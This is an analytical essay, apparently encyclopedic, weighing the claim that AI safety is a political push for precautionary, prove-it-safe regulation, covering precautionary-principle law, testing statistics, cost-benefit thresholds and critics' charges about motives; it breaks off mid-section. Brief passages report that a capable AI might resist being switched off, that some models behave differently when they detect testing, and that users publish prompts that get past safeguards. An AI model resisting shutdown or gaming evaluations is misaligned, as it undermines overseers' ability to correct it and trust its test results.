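# The claim that "AI safety" is a political project to impose precautionary rules on AI

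## What the claim says and the ideas it rests on

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. The AI safety movement is a looser group of researchers, advocacy groups, funders and company staff who push for action on that research, especially to prevent severe harms that more advanced systems might cause. Some critics argue that the whole enterprise is fundamentally political. They say its supporters combine very different worries about AI into one demand, that developers prove a system harmless before releasing it, and that this demand comes from ideology or self-interest rather than from research findings about the technology.

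In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a version of this claim against Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He said the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that firms shape regulation to serve themselves. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and urged companies to be open about what they are building, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

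The general claim contains three assertions:

- The movement bundles separate concerns (loss of control, catastrophe and bias) into one agenda.
- That agenda would make developers prove their systems harmless before release.
- The agenda has its source in politics and not in technical findings.

Any of these assertions could be true while the others are false. If a legislature required proof of safety for the most capable models because of solid laboratory evidence, and left bias to ordinary discrimination law, the assertion about proof would be right, but those about bundling and motive would be wrong. If the movement were an ideological coalition that asked for nothing stricter than the publication of test results, the assertion about motive would be right, but the one about proof would be wrong.

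The assertions also call for different evidence. Checking the bundling means looking at who works on which problem and who supports which proposals. Checking the burden on developers means reading the laws and bills. The assertion about the source is harder to check because it requires judging both people's reasons and the quality of the technical findings.

The claim is harder still to assess because "political" can mean several things. In its mildest sense, it means that a decision depends on values that people dispute. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) uses the word neutrally when it describes judging how much risk a society should accept as "an eminently political responsibility". Science may estimate how likely a harm is, but measurement cannot determine how much harm is worth accepting for a given benefit. In this sense,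 a decision to leave AI alone is as political as a decision to restrict it. Calling a decision political becomes an accusation only when someone has passed off a value judgement as a scientific result.

People also use "political" to describe the organised pursuit of power. In Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Ben Landau-Taylor writes about the "political strategy of the AI Doomer coalition" and judges it hopeless ("doomer" is an unfriendly nickname for people who expect AI to destroy humanity). He treats the coalition like any other faction that wants something from government, which doesn't imply that its members are insincere or wrong.

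Sacks goes further with the word "fear-mongering" and alleges bad faith, meaning that the speaker spreads alarm for gain. Evidence of lobbying does not establish this, and neither does evidence that the speaker stands to profit, because people can profit from warnings they believe. Critics and defenders often switch between these meanings. Showing that AI safety groups have money, allies and a legislative programme supports the charge of organised power but does little to support the charge of bad faith.

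### The three kinds of concern

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. The mathematician Olle Häggström gives a standard example in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). A system is usually more likely to reach its goal, whatever the goal is, if it keeps running, so a sufficiently intelligent system can be expected to resist attempts to switch it off, even if nobody built in a wish to survive.

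Catastrophe concerns the size of the harm, and it can happen without any loss of control. A model that does exactly what its user asks could help that user make and spread a dangerous virus. Catastrophe and loss of control overlap, since a system that had escaped control might cause a disaster, but the remedies differ. Restricting access to a model helps guard against malicious users, but does much less about a system with aims of its own.

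Algorithmic bias occurs when an automated system systematically treats some groups worse than others. For example, a program that sorts job applications might rate women lower than equally qualified men. This bias harms particular people now, and an investigator can look for it in the program's past decisions.

Writers disagree about which of these the term "AI safety" covers. Häggström uses it for work on control and human extinction, and uses "AI ethics" for work on bias, misinformation, privacy and AI's energy use, though he grants that the border is blurred. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes a wider concept, in which research into bias, misinformation and privacy is continuous with the field's traditional core topics. Hostile writers also group these subjects together. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in a 2023 manifesto quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts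 his own cause* (2023), listed "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and the "Precautionary Principle" among the names of a single campaign against technology. A few days after first attacking Anthropic over safety, Sacks extended his accusations to bias, claiming that the company had an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI", as 404 Media reported ("woke" is a hostile word for left-wing ideas about race and gender).

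### Weak and strong precaution

The last name on Andreessen's list, the precautionary principle, comes from environmental law. It is a family of rules that allow or require action against a possible serious harm before science has established it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, one of its best-known critics, counted at least twenty mutually incompatible definitions in *Precautions & nature* (2008). He arranges them from weak versions, which he thinks no reasonable person could object to, to strong ones that would overturn existing regulatory policy.

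The earlier statement of the precautionary principle is in the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Under Principle 15, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty ..." cost-effective protective measures.

This is weak precaution. It removes only one excuse for delay, so a government that prefers to wait may still argue that the threat is too small or that the available measures cost too much. Principle 15 also prescribes no particular measure, so either a research programme or a ban could satisfy it, and it does not assign the burden of proof.

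The other text came from a January 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators at Wingspread, a conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened the meeting and published the text in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The participants wrote that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". This is close to Rio, but they added that "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public" should carry the burden of proof.

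The side with the burden of proof must produce the evidence, and loses the dispute if it can't. The burden matters most when nobody knows the answer, as is usual with a new technology. An activity whose risks are unknown is more likely to go ahead if the public must show that it is harmful than if its proponent must show that it is safe.

The Wingspread text also has a lower threshold for action. It applies to "threats of harm" and does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, as Sunstein pointed out in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*. Noah Sachs, a law professor who defends strong precaution, does include the word "serious" in his definition in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011). In his version, a serious threat creates a presumption in favour of regulation even where scientists do not fully understand the threat, and whoever wants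 to carry on the activity has to overcome that presumption. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, attacks strong precaution but describes it in much the same way, as a burden on those who create potential risks.

Who has to prove that an activity is safe and how much they have to prove are separate questions, which the phrase "prove it harmless" obscures. The Wingspread statement sets no standard of proof. In its announcement, SEHN wrote that those responsible for an activity must "vouch for its harmlessness", a standard that almost nothing could meet if taken literally. Sachs denies that strong precaution means eliminating all risk, and his proposed licensing system for chemicals would require manufacturers to show that their products pose no significant risk. A legislature can therefore move the burden of proof onto developers and still set a standard that many of them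 would meet.

Critics of AI regulation tend to define the precautionary principle by its strictest form. Adam Thierer, a policy scholar and longtime critic of precaution in technology, describes it in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) as the rule that creators must first prove their inventions "will not cause any theoretical harms". He adds that under almost all varieties of the principle, innovation is guilty until proven innocent. This is a fair description of SEHN's announcement but not of Principle 15, which does not require anyone to prove innocence. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) reported that most experts do not think the principle in itself calls for bans or a reversed burden of proof. So people who invoke "precaution" about AI do not necessarily want developers to prove that their systems are harmless.

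*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, explicitly bases a duty of states to regulate AI on the precautionary principle. It opens with a definition that follows the Rio Declaration, under which governments should not delay preventive measures for lack of full scientific certainty when a harm may be irreversible. A further argument is needed to show that such a duty should also shift the burden of proof onto developers.

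### Approval before release and liability after harm

The most direct way to write strong precaution into law is to require prior approval, such as a licence, before a firm may release a product. Sachs cites the US Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs as an existing example. In its 2000 communication, the European Commission wrote that countries requiring authorisation before marketing treat certain products "as dangerous unless and until businesses do the scientific work" of showing that they are safe.

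Even in Europe, producers have to prove that their products are safe only in exceptional cases. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the European Union's official summary, they must do so for medicines, pesticides and food additives, but for most other products consumers and their associations have to demonstrate the danger. Authorities may move the burden of proof onto a producer in a particular case, but the Commission refused to make that a general rule.

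Under after-the-fact liability, by contrast, anyone may release a product but must answer in court for the harm it does. The Rio Declaration also commits states, in Principle 13, to develop law on liability and compensation for victims of pollution. Thierer mostly prefers remedies of this kind for AI, listing civil suits, class actions, contract law, product recalls and consumer protection. These remedies fit what he and others call permissionless innovation, the view that the law should allow new technology by default and restrict it only on evidence of concrete harm.

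Many US rules fall between the two. An agency may restrict a product before anyone has been hurt, but it bears the burden of proof. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, as it stood when Sachs wrote, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical.

Suppose a company is about to release a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, and its tests have not settled whether the model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. If the company needs prior approval and bears the burden of proof, it holds the model back until it can satisfy the authority. If an agency bears the burden instead, the company releases the model, because the agency cannot prove the danger. Under liability, the company also releases the model, and if an outbreak follows, the victims have to trace the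 virus back to the model before they can recover damages. Principle 15 alone would only stop a government from giving scientific doubt as its reason for doing nothing, and would not determine which of these outcomes follows.

The arrangements can also be combined. A drug company needs approval and can still face lawsuits, and SEHN wanted both, with proponents responsible for safety beforehand and for damage afterwards. Legislators can also regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring or lending, and leave the underlying models alone. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers regulating uses and relying on lawsuits as ways to govern frontier developers, and finds limits in each.

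### Who makes the claim and who rejects it

The critics have different backgrounds, and few of them assert all three parts. Among libertarian policy scholars, Thierer concentrates on precaution. Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech disputes the source of the worry. The subtitle of his article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes AI with general human-level ability as an illusion that distracts those who govern digital technology. Andreessen speaks for a group of investors. The critics among US officials include Sacks and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios. Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi that "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity" become excuses for centralised management, then warned of tyrannical control in the name of safety (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Some critics on the left, among them Hanna and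 Bender (2025) in *The Myth of AGI*, also treat talk of superhuman machines as ideology. But left-wing critics generally want more action on bias and other present harms, so they share little with Andreessen except suspicion about motives. On the other side, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei rejected Sacks's accusation, and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped to set up the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute, thinks human extinction is more likely than not unless governments change course. He defended that view to a sceptical interviewer, Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* Druzin and colleagues accept the word "precaution" and regard precaution as a legal duty.

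## The case against making developers prove safety first

A critic can object to making developers prove safety first on the grounds that no developer could do so and that keeping a useful product off the market also hurts people. These objections apply even if every AI safety researcher is sincere.

### Learning by trial and error

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has made this case for longer than most. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he calls precaution the "mother, may I" approach to policy, after the children's game in which players must ask before taking a step. His central point is that engineers find out whether a technology is safe by releasing it, seeing where it fails and correcting it, which also makes the product cheaper and better. Thierer calls this the learning curve. A law that forbids release until the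 developer has shown that the design is safe cuts off much of the experience that would have taught the developer how to make it safe.

The harm done by such a rule is also harder to see than an injury caused by a product, because the people who would have been helped by a product that never appeared don't know who they are. Thierer adds in his Technology Liberation Front essay that regulators who write rules in advance guard against some hazards that never develop and miss others that nobody anticipated. The rules then stay in place. He cites a 2017 survey in which Deloitte found that US agencies had never updated 68% of federal regulations.

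His favourite cautionary example is nuclear power, which he says precautionary regulation has nearly eliminated. That is an exaggeration, since reactors still supply nearly a fifth of American electricity, but the United States has built very few new ones since the 1980s.

The law professor Gregory Dickinson reaches a similar position from legal theory. In *Law Proofing the Future*, he argues that legislators cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge needed to write a good technology-specific rule, and that the largest firms end up shaping the rule. He would rather rely on the general law of injury, contract and fraud, which courts can extend to new cases. He cites Mississippi's age checks for social media as an example of a rule that favours incumbents, after which the small platform Bluesky stopped operating in the state.

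The case against requiring proof of safety first assumes that people survive their mistakes and can correct them. Thierer, for example, quotes the writer Virginia Postrel's description of mistakes as "the correctable by-products of experimentation". This assumption holds for most software. A bad recommendation system annoys its users, and the company fixes it. But if a model helped start an epidemic, people would learn from the mistake only after others had died, and correcting the model would not undo the epidemic.

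Thierer makes an exception for such cases, but its scope is unclear. In the 2022 essay he allows the most extreme controls where harms are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb", and he names autonomous weapons as an example. In the interview the list ends "irreversible, and catastrophic". Under the "or" version, an unlikely harm can qualify if it is catastrophic, so the exception might cover some frontier models. The "and" version requires the harm to be highly probable and immediate as well, and almost no forecast about future AI would qualify. This narrower reading fits the rest of his writing better, because he also insists that critics prove a risk by formal cost-benefit analysis before anyone restricts a product.

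The R Street Institute's summary of another of his papers argues that people generally reject a presumption of guilt as unfair to individuals, so the law should not apply one to innovations. But courts presume innocence because most people think it worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one. Whether it is worse to block a safe model than to release a dangerous one depends on how much good the first would do and how much damage the second would cause, and criminal law doesn't help us estimate either. The summary also argues that heavy regulation would weaken the United States against China. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the opposite may be true, because if the military lowers its safety thresholds to adopt AI quickly, adversaries can exploit the flaws.

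### Why testing cannot prove a system harmless

There is a stronger form of the complaint that developers could never meet the burden, and it rests on elementary statistics. Suppose that a model gives dangerous help in a fixed share *r* of its uses, and that testers run *n* independent trials. Each trial goes well with probability 1 − *r*, so all of them go well with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. Testers who have seen no failures want to know how large *r* could be before so clean a record would have been surprising. By convention, statisticians draw the line at a 5% chance:

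(1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is almost exactly −*r*. Therefore

*r* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model completes *n* trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 clean trials, that limit is about 3%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials, or about 4.7 million trials if one of them fails. The limit never reaches zero, however many trials the testers run, so if the law required a developer to prove that a model never does harm, the developer could not do so by testing.

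Even a guaranteed failure rate of one in a million may not be low enough. At that rate, a model that handles 100 million requests a day would still fail 100 times a day. This matters little if the failures are rude answers, but much more testing is needed if a single failure could cause a catastrophe. Over *N* uses, the chance of at least one failure is roughly *N* × *r*, where *r* is the failure rate per use. To keep that chance below some limit *q*, testers need about 3*N*/*q* clean trials, which is always more than the number of uses. For a billion uses and a limit of 1%, that is 300 billion trials.

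The rule of three also makes test results look stronger than they are, because it assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use. Neither assumption holds for a model that anyone can use. Testers often produce many prompts by rewording a few, and a model that handles one wording safely will probably handle the next. If three million prompts are variants of 1,000 questions, and the variants of each question all succeed or fail together, the testers have in effect run only 1,000 trials, and the bound on the failure rate is three in a thousand.

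Some users also search for prompts that get past the safeguards, so real requests are not a random sample. Anyone who finds such a prompt can publish it, and thousands of people can then reproduce the failure. A developer may change the model after the tests or connect it to new tools. Some models can also tell when they are being tested and behave differently, in which case even a perfectly representative set of questions would give misleading results.

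Another difficulty is that a person or program has to recognise the dangerous answers. If the grader misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

So testing could never satisfy the rule as Thierer describes it. But few proposals require that much, and even Sachs's licensing system for chemicals would require manufacturers only to rule out significant risk. Regulators in other fields accept a stated level of risk and consider a product's design and safeguards as well as its trials, as in the structured arguments that engineers call safety cases. The rule of three shows that testing can prove much less than people might hope, but it is no reason to skip the tests, which can still reveal a danger. One failure in the first hundred trials is enough to show that a model is not ready.

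### When every option carries a risk

Cass Sunstein's argument is more general and would apply even if proving safety cost little. In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2005) calls the precautionary principle incoherent because every option carries risks and precautions create dangers of their own. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) had already set out the argument in detail. It takes the principle in its strong form, which requires regulation whenever a risk is scientifically plausible, whatever the cost. Sunstein points out that regulation usually poses a plausible risk too, and that doing nothing also carries a risk. Read literally, the principle therefore forbids every option and gives no guidance.

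Sunstein describes three ways regulation can do harm. It can withhold a benefit, as when a slow review keeps a good drug from patients. It can push people towards a substitute with its own dangers, as when a country gives up nuclear power and probably burns more coal. It can also make people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. His example of this third harm is a US proposal to tighten the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion, at more than $200 million a year. On the least favourable estimate, the tighter limit would save six lives a year. The lowest estimate he cites for the loss of income that leads to one death is $7 million, which means the same spending could cause about 30 deaths a year. Sunstein endorses none of these figures, but his argument needs such deaths only to be possible, because strong precaution requires no more than a possible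 harm.

Sunstein thinks people find the precautionary principle useful, even if it is empty, because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, they think nature is kinder than it is, and they worry about whatever comes easily to mind. Each of these tendencies makes people warier of new technology. In AI, the neglected risk might be that withholding a model lets criminals find a software flaw that the model would have found first.

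*A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, gives the best-known reply to the objection that the precautionary principle forbids everything. Gardiner accepts that the unrestricted principle is unworkable and limits it to cases that suit maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, he requires that decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, that they care little for gains above the minimum the cautious option guarantees, and that the other options have outcomes they could not accept. He adds that the outcomes considered must be realistic. The restricted principle selects one option instead of forbidding them all, and it does not apply to most of Sunstein's examples, where officials have usable probability estimates and the gains matter to them.

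Whether frontier AI meets Gardiner's conditions is less clear than either side tends to assume. Many people on both sides agree that nobody has reliable probabilities. The condition about gains is harder to settle. Maximin is the wrong rule for someone who expects AI to speed up cures for major diseases, because that person cares very much about what caution would give up. But the conditions may hold for someone who thinks society would be fine with the models it already has.

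Other philosophers doubt that the precautionary principle can be rescued, even in theory. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that the precautions people take in navigation are too varied for one core principle to capture, or for anyone to rank by strength. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, examines the philosopher Martin Peterson's mathematical case that the principle becomes incoherent once stated precisely enough to use as a decision rule. Sunstein has not settled the matter either. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he considers regulation when no one can assign probabilities, and warns that his conclusion might read as a "(mildly desperate) request for help".

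### Putting numbers on the decision

If there are risks on both sides, the obvious course is to weigh them. Let *B* be the benefit of releasing a system that turns out to be safe, *H* the harm of releasing one that turns out to be dangerous, and *p* the probability that it is dangerous. This *p* describes the whole system and should not be confused with the failure rate *r* of a single use. Count holding the system back as zero. The expected value of release is then

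(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *H*

which is positive when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *H*).

The threshold falls quickly as the possible harm grows. If the harm would be as large as the benefit, release is worthwhile at any probability of danger below one half. The probability must be below 10% if the harm would be nine times the benefit, below 1% if it would be 99 times, and below about one in a million if it would be a million times. Much of the disagreement between Thierer and the people he criticises may arise because he has in mind products for which *H* is modest, while they have in mind a few for which it is enormous.

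Suppose that the harm would be 99 times the benefit, so that the threshold is 1%, and that competent people put *p* anywhere between 0.1% and 10%. If the developer has to show that *p* is below 1%, it fails and the system stays unreleased. If an agency has to show that *p* is above 1%, it fails too, and the developer releases the system. The system and the evidence are the same in both cases, so whoever assigned the burden of proof decided the outcome. The burden of proof makes no difference when all the estimates fall on the same side of the threshold.

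In this example, wrongly releasing the system is about ten times as bad as wrongly holding it back. Holding it back forfeits an expected gain of about 0.9 *B* if *p* is 0.1%, while releasing it brings an expected loss of about 9 *B* if *p* is 10%. A person who thought the two figures equally likely would hold the system back, since they average about 5%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object to that last step. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that a sound probability estimate needs either a record of similar events, as insurers have for car accidents, or an exact model, as poker players have of the deck. Neither exists for AI catastrophe, so the estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. They add that *B* and *H* are just as uncertain, since a restriction might make a catastrophe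 more likely. This is a good reason to distrust any single figure for *p*, but a government still has to choose, because allowing release and forbidding it both amount to acting as if *p* were on one side of the threshold.

Testing is a cheaper option than refusal, and a different rule applies to it. Suppose that a test delays release at a cost *D*, that it catches a share *s* of dangerous systems, and that the developer would otherwise go ahead. The developer pays *D* every time. With probability *p* the system is dangerous, and with probability *s* the test then reveals the danger and prevents the harm. So the test is worth running when

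*s* × *p* × *H* > *D*

If the same system's benefit would arrive evenly over three years, a month's delay loses about 0.028 *B*. At the most optimistic estimate, *p* = 0.1%, a test that catches half of all dangers saves an expected 0.0495 *B*, which is about what almost two months of delay would lose. A one-month test therefore saves more than it loses at every estimate in the range, even though the same people disagree about whether to release the system.

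If the example were an ordinary product, whose possible harm only equals its benefit, the test would justify a delay of about half a day at *p* = 0.1%. A compulsory month of testing for every chatbot and photo filter would not be worth the delay, as Thierer says.

Because a test can wrongly fail a safe system, how the authority treats a failed test can matter more than whether it requires one. If the test fails one safe system in ten and the authority bans those systems for good, the expected loss is about 0.1 *B*, and at the optimistic estimate the test does more harm than good. If the authority only requires another month of examination, false alarms add about a tenth of a month to the expected delay, which hardly matters.

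### Governing applications or models

In *Artificial General Intelligence*, published in the Journal of Cyber Policy in 2025, Milton Mueller argues that governments should govern particular applications of AI rather than the models themselves. He therefore thinks that advocates of approval before release want to examine the wrong thing. In the earlier *Rethinking AI Governance*, he argued that the problems people attribute to AI had already arisen with the internet and earlier computing, so no clear line separates the governance of AI applications from that of the wider digital economy. In his view, most proposals to govern AI would let one part of that economy determine how the whole is governed, and some would need extraordinary centralisations of power.

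His position has practical appeal. One language model can screen job applicants, summarise a patient's notes and help a pupil with algebra. Each use has its own dangers, and employers, hospitals and schools already answer to authorities that know something about those dangers. A licensing body for the model would have to foresee every use. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is impossible for a general-purpose system, and give the example of phishing, in which a criminal tricks an employee into revealing a password. The criminal may ask a model to write a persuasive email. The model has no information about whether the email is for marketing or for fraud, since the harm lies in how the criminal combines it with stolen personal details and a false website. Testing the model's answers one by one would find nothing wrong. They conclude that the main defences belong outside the model, in email filters,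 browsers and staff training.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* presents the critics' case alongside a reply from supporters of rules for models. They argue that measures at training and release can reduce later misuse, and some add that the developer can most efficiently prevent outputs that are harmful in themselves. Rules for applications work when an authority can reach the deployer, such as a hospital that could lose its licence, but someone who wants to make a virus at home will not comply with them. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy, and no later rule about applications can recall it.

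Mueller would consider part of this reply irrelevant, because he denies that machines can become autonomous in the way that loss of control requires. If he is right, the case for governing models rests on human misuse alone, which would make it narrower but would still cover the virus.

### Resilience in place of precaution

Critics of precaution are often libertarians, but Narayanan and Kapoor are not. They expect AI to be as consequential as electricity, but they call it a "normal" technology because they think it will spread through society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that people can remain in control of it. They oppose requiring approval before release because they think regulators cannot know the risks in advance. They prefer liability but consider it limited, because it is hard to trace the cause of a harm in court.

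They prefer resilience, a term they take from the scholars Marchant and Stevens, who define it as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". A resilient society prepares before it knows where the harm will come from. To guard against biological attack, for instance, companies that make DNA to order would screen those orders, and governments would track dangerous materials. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI. Resilience lowers *H* in the release threshold. If better defences cut the possible harm from 99 times the benefit to nine times, a release that was reasonable only below a 1% chance of danger becomes reasonable below 10%.

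They argue that licensing can make matters worse. They group it with export controls and bans on open models as nonproliferation, meaning an attempt to limit who has powerful AI. If only a few companies may build such models, a flaw in one model exposes everyone who relies on it, and outside researchers who might have found the flaw have less access. Defenders also lose tools like the language models Google built into its software for finding bugs in open-source programs.

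They also make a political objection, that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, such as a forecast of superintelligence. But bystanders can also reasonably reject the risk that a developer imposes on them by releasing a model, so the principle by itself does not favour the developer.

Narayanan and Kapoor want government to play a large role. Their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory reporting of adverse events, whistleblower protections, stronger social safety nets, and possibly taxes on AI companies to pay for journalism and the arts. They call the choice between regulation and innovation a false one. Thierer shares their dislike of prior approval, but he seems unlikely to endorse this list.

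They returned to the subject in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, after the journalist Derek Thompson had argued that AI was dangerous enough to justify restricting what companies may release. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harms, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking through executive power. A licensing law would have the first two features but could avoid the third if a legislature passed it. They do not rule out such measures, but they ask for stronger justification the more of these features an intervention has. They place voluntary evaluation before release low on this scale, and say that if done well it could give defenders time to prepare. The testing rule recommends something similar for high-harm systems.

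Their main practical argument is that restrictions would delay the spread of AI only briefly. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the methods for building AI are widely known. They estimate that publicly available models lag the best closed ones by a few months. A government that wanted to lengthen that lag would have to restrict open models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps eventually the movement of researchers. They recall that the US government once imposed export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later gave up those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

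The argument for resilience is strongest where the attacker is human and must still act in the physical world or get through somebody's network. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) also argues that resilience should be central to national AI strategy, because damaging AI incidents may become persistent.

This case is weaker when the risk is loss of control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that controlling AI does not seem particularly hard, and that the limits on a system's power lie largely outside it, where it cannot remove them by improving itself. The AI Futures Project rejects this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years of writing, and to become so capable that present judgements about what AI cannot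 do no longer hold. If it is right, defences that take decades to build will arrive too late. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their own recommendations, such as encouraging open models, would make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They advise governments to proceed cautiously with those and be ready to change course.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay concedes that US policy on resilience has been underwhelming, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies remain poorly defended. Building resilience requires money from the legislature and years of work by thousands of institutions, many of which have never employed a security specialist, while a licensing rule requires one competent agency and a few companies to obey it.

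## The case that the movement is driven by belief or interest

Other critics focus mainly on the movement's motives but disagree about what they are. Some say the AI safety movement sincerely believes a doctrine that goes beyond the evidence. Others say companies spread alarm because they profit from it. These charges require different evidence, and they conflict when applied to the same person, since someone who invents a danger for profit doesn't believe in it.

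### A movement of believers

In a January 2025 essay in Palladium, Ben Landau-Taylor charges that ideology drives the activists who want to slow AI down to "buy time". He reasons that extra time helps only if the people in charge at the critical moment will handle it better than today's leaders would. He thinks American institutions are getting worse, so a delay of five or ten years could easily hand the problem to a less competent government. One remaining reason to expect improvement is that the activists themselves will have gained power by then. He writes that slowing AI down becomes coherent for people who plan to take power personally and need more time to do it.

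A delay might also give research on controlling AI time to catch up, whoever is in office. Landau-Taylor reports that activists make this argument, but most of his reply is about the quality of government.

Landau-Taylor's history of the movement is a stronger criticism. Peter Thiel, the first investor in the AI company DeepMind, met its founder at an event held by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute. Yudkowsky did more than any other writer to spread the fear of superintelligent machines, and OpenAI's founders drew on his arguments about how powerful such machines could be. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, gave OpenAI $30 million and received a seat on its board. So people who feared the technology helped to start the companies that now build it. That is a good reason to doubt their judgement, but hardly their sincerity. The movement also does not look like a disciplined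 party. Landau-Taylor himself says that its members disagree vehemently about policy, with some wanting strict export controls against China and others a treaty with it.

He also compares the movement to early Christianity and Marxism, whose leaders said the great change would come at some unknown time while their followers expected it soon. He adds that such patterns have no direct bearing on whether a prophecy is true. He thinks the philosophical arguments about superintelligence are strong enough to justify technical research, but not laws to slow AI down.

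In *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe* (2026), an article for the libertarian magazine Reason, Matthew Petti describes an "almost religious belief" that superintelligence will soon supplant humanity. People who think one uncontrolled project could kill everyone will want few projects, all closely watched. Petti thinks this would give an unaccountable monopoly control of the technology and leave the public without the knowledge and tools to defend itself.

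Petti's main evidence is *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by several well-known members of the movement. Even in the happier one, the US government forces the AI companies to merge under presidential control, and a benevolent AI eventually runs a world government. *AI 2027* presents this scenario as a forecast and says it does not endorse many of the choices in it, so it is weak evidence of what the movement wants. But Petti is right that fear of a single fatal project favours concentrating control. Whether that concentration is worthwhile depends on whether the fear is justified, which he disputes separately. He questions, for instance, whether an AI that improved itself would become uncontrollable, and whether greater intelligence would be enough to overcome human institutions.

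Petti borrows part of his diagnosis from the philosopher Émile Torres, who criticises the movement from the left. Torres uses the acronym TESCREAL for a family of overlapping doctrines that includes effective altruism, which tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Torres thinks the companies racing to build superintelligence and the activists trying to stop them share one vision of the future, and that their quarrel is a "narcissism of small differences", a phrase that Reason quotes. Petti uses this diagnosis to argue against restricting AI research, while most left-wing critics want tighter rules on the same companies.

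Michael Lind makes a looser charge in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026). The charge, made in the headline, is that people are panicking, which requires neither a doctrine nor a plan. His policy argument, which doesn't depend on whether anyone has panicked, is that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with any threat from AI. He notes that President Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, had both just taken roughly that position. Like Milton Mueller, he wants regulators to look at AI's uses, because "There is no 'one' AI."

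### A business that profits from alarm

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture and called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch reported. His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan attacked an "AI safety industrial complex" and accused safety groups of using their influence in California to make law for the whole country, according to Nolan.

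A large company may gain from a rule that it also has to obey, because compliance often costs about the same whatever the size of the firm. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would have to spend all of its revenue.

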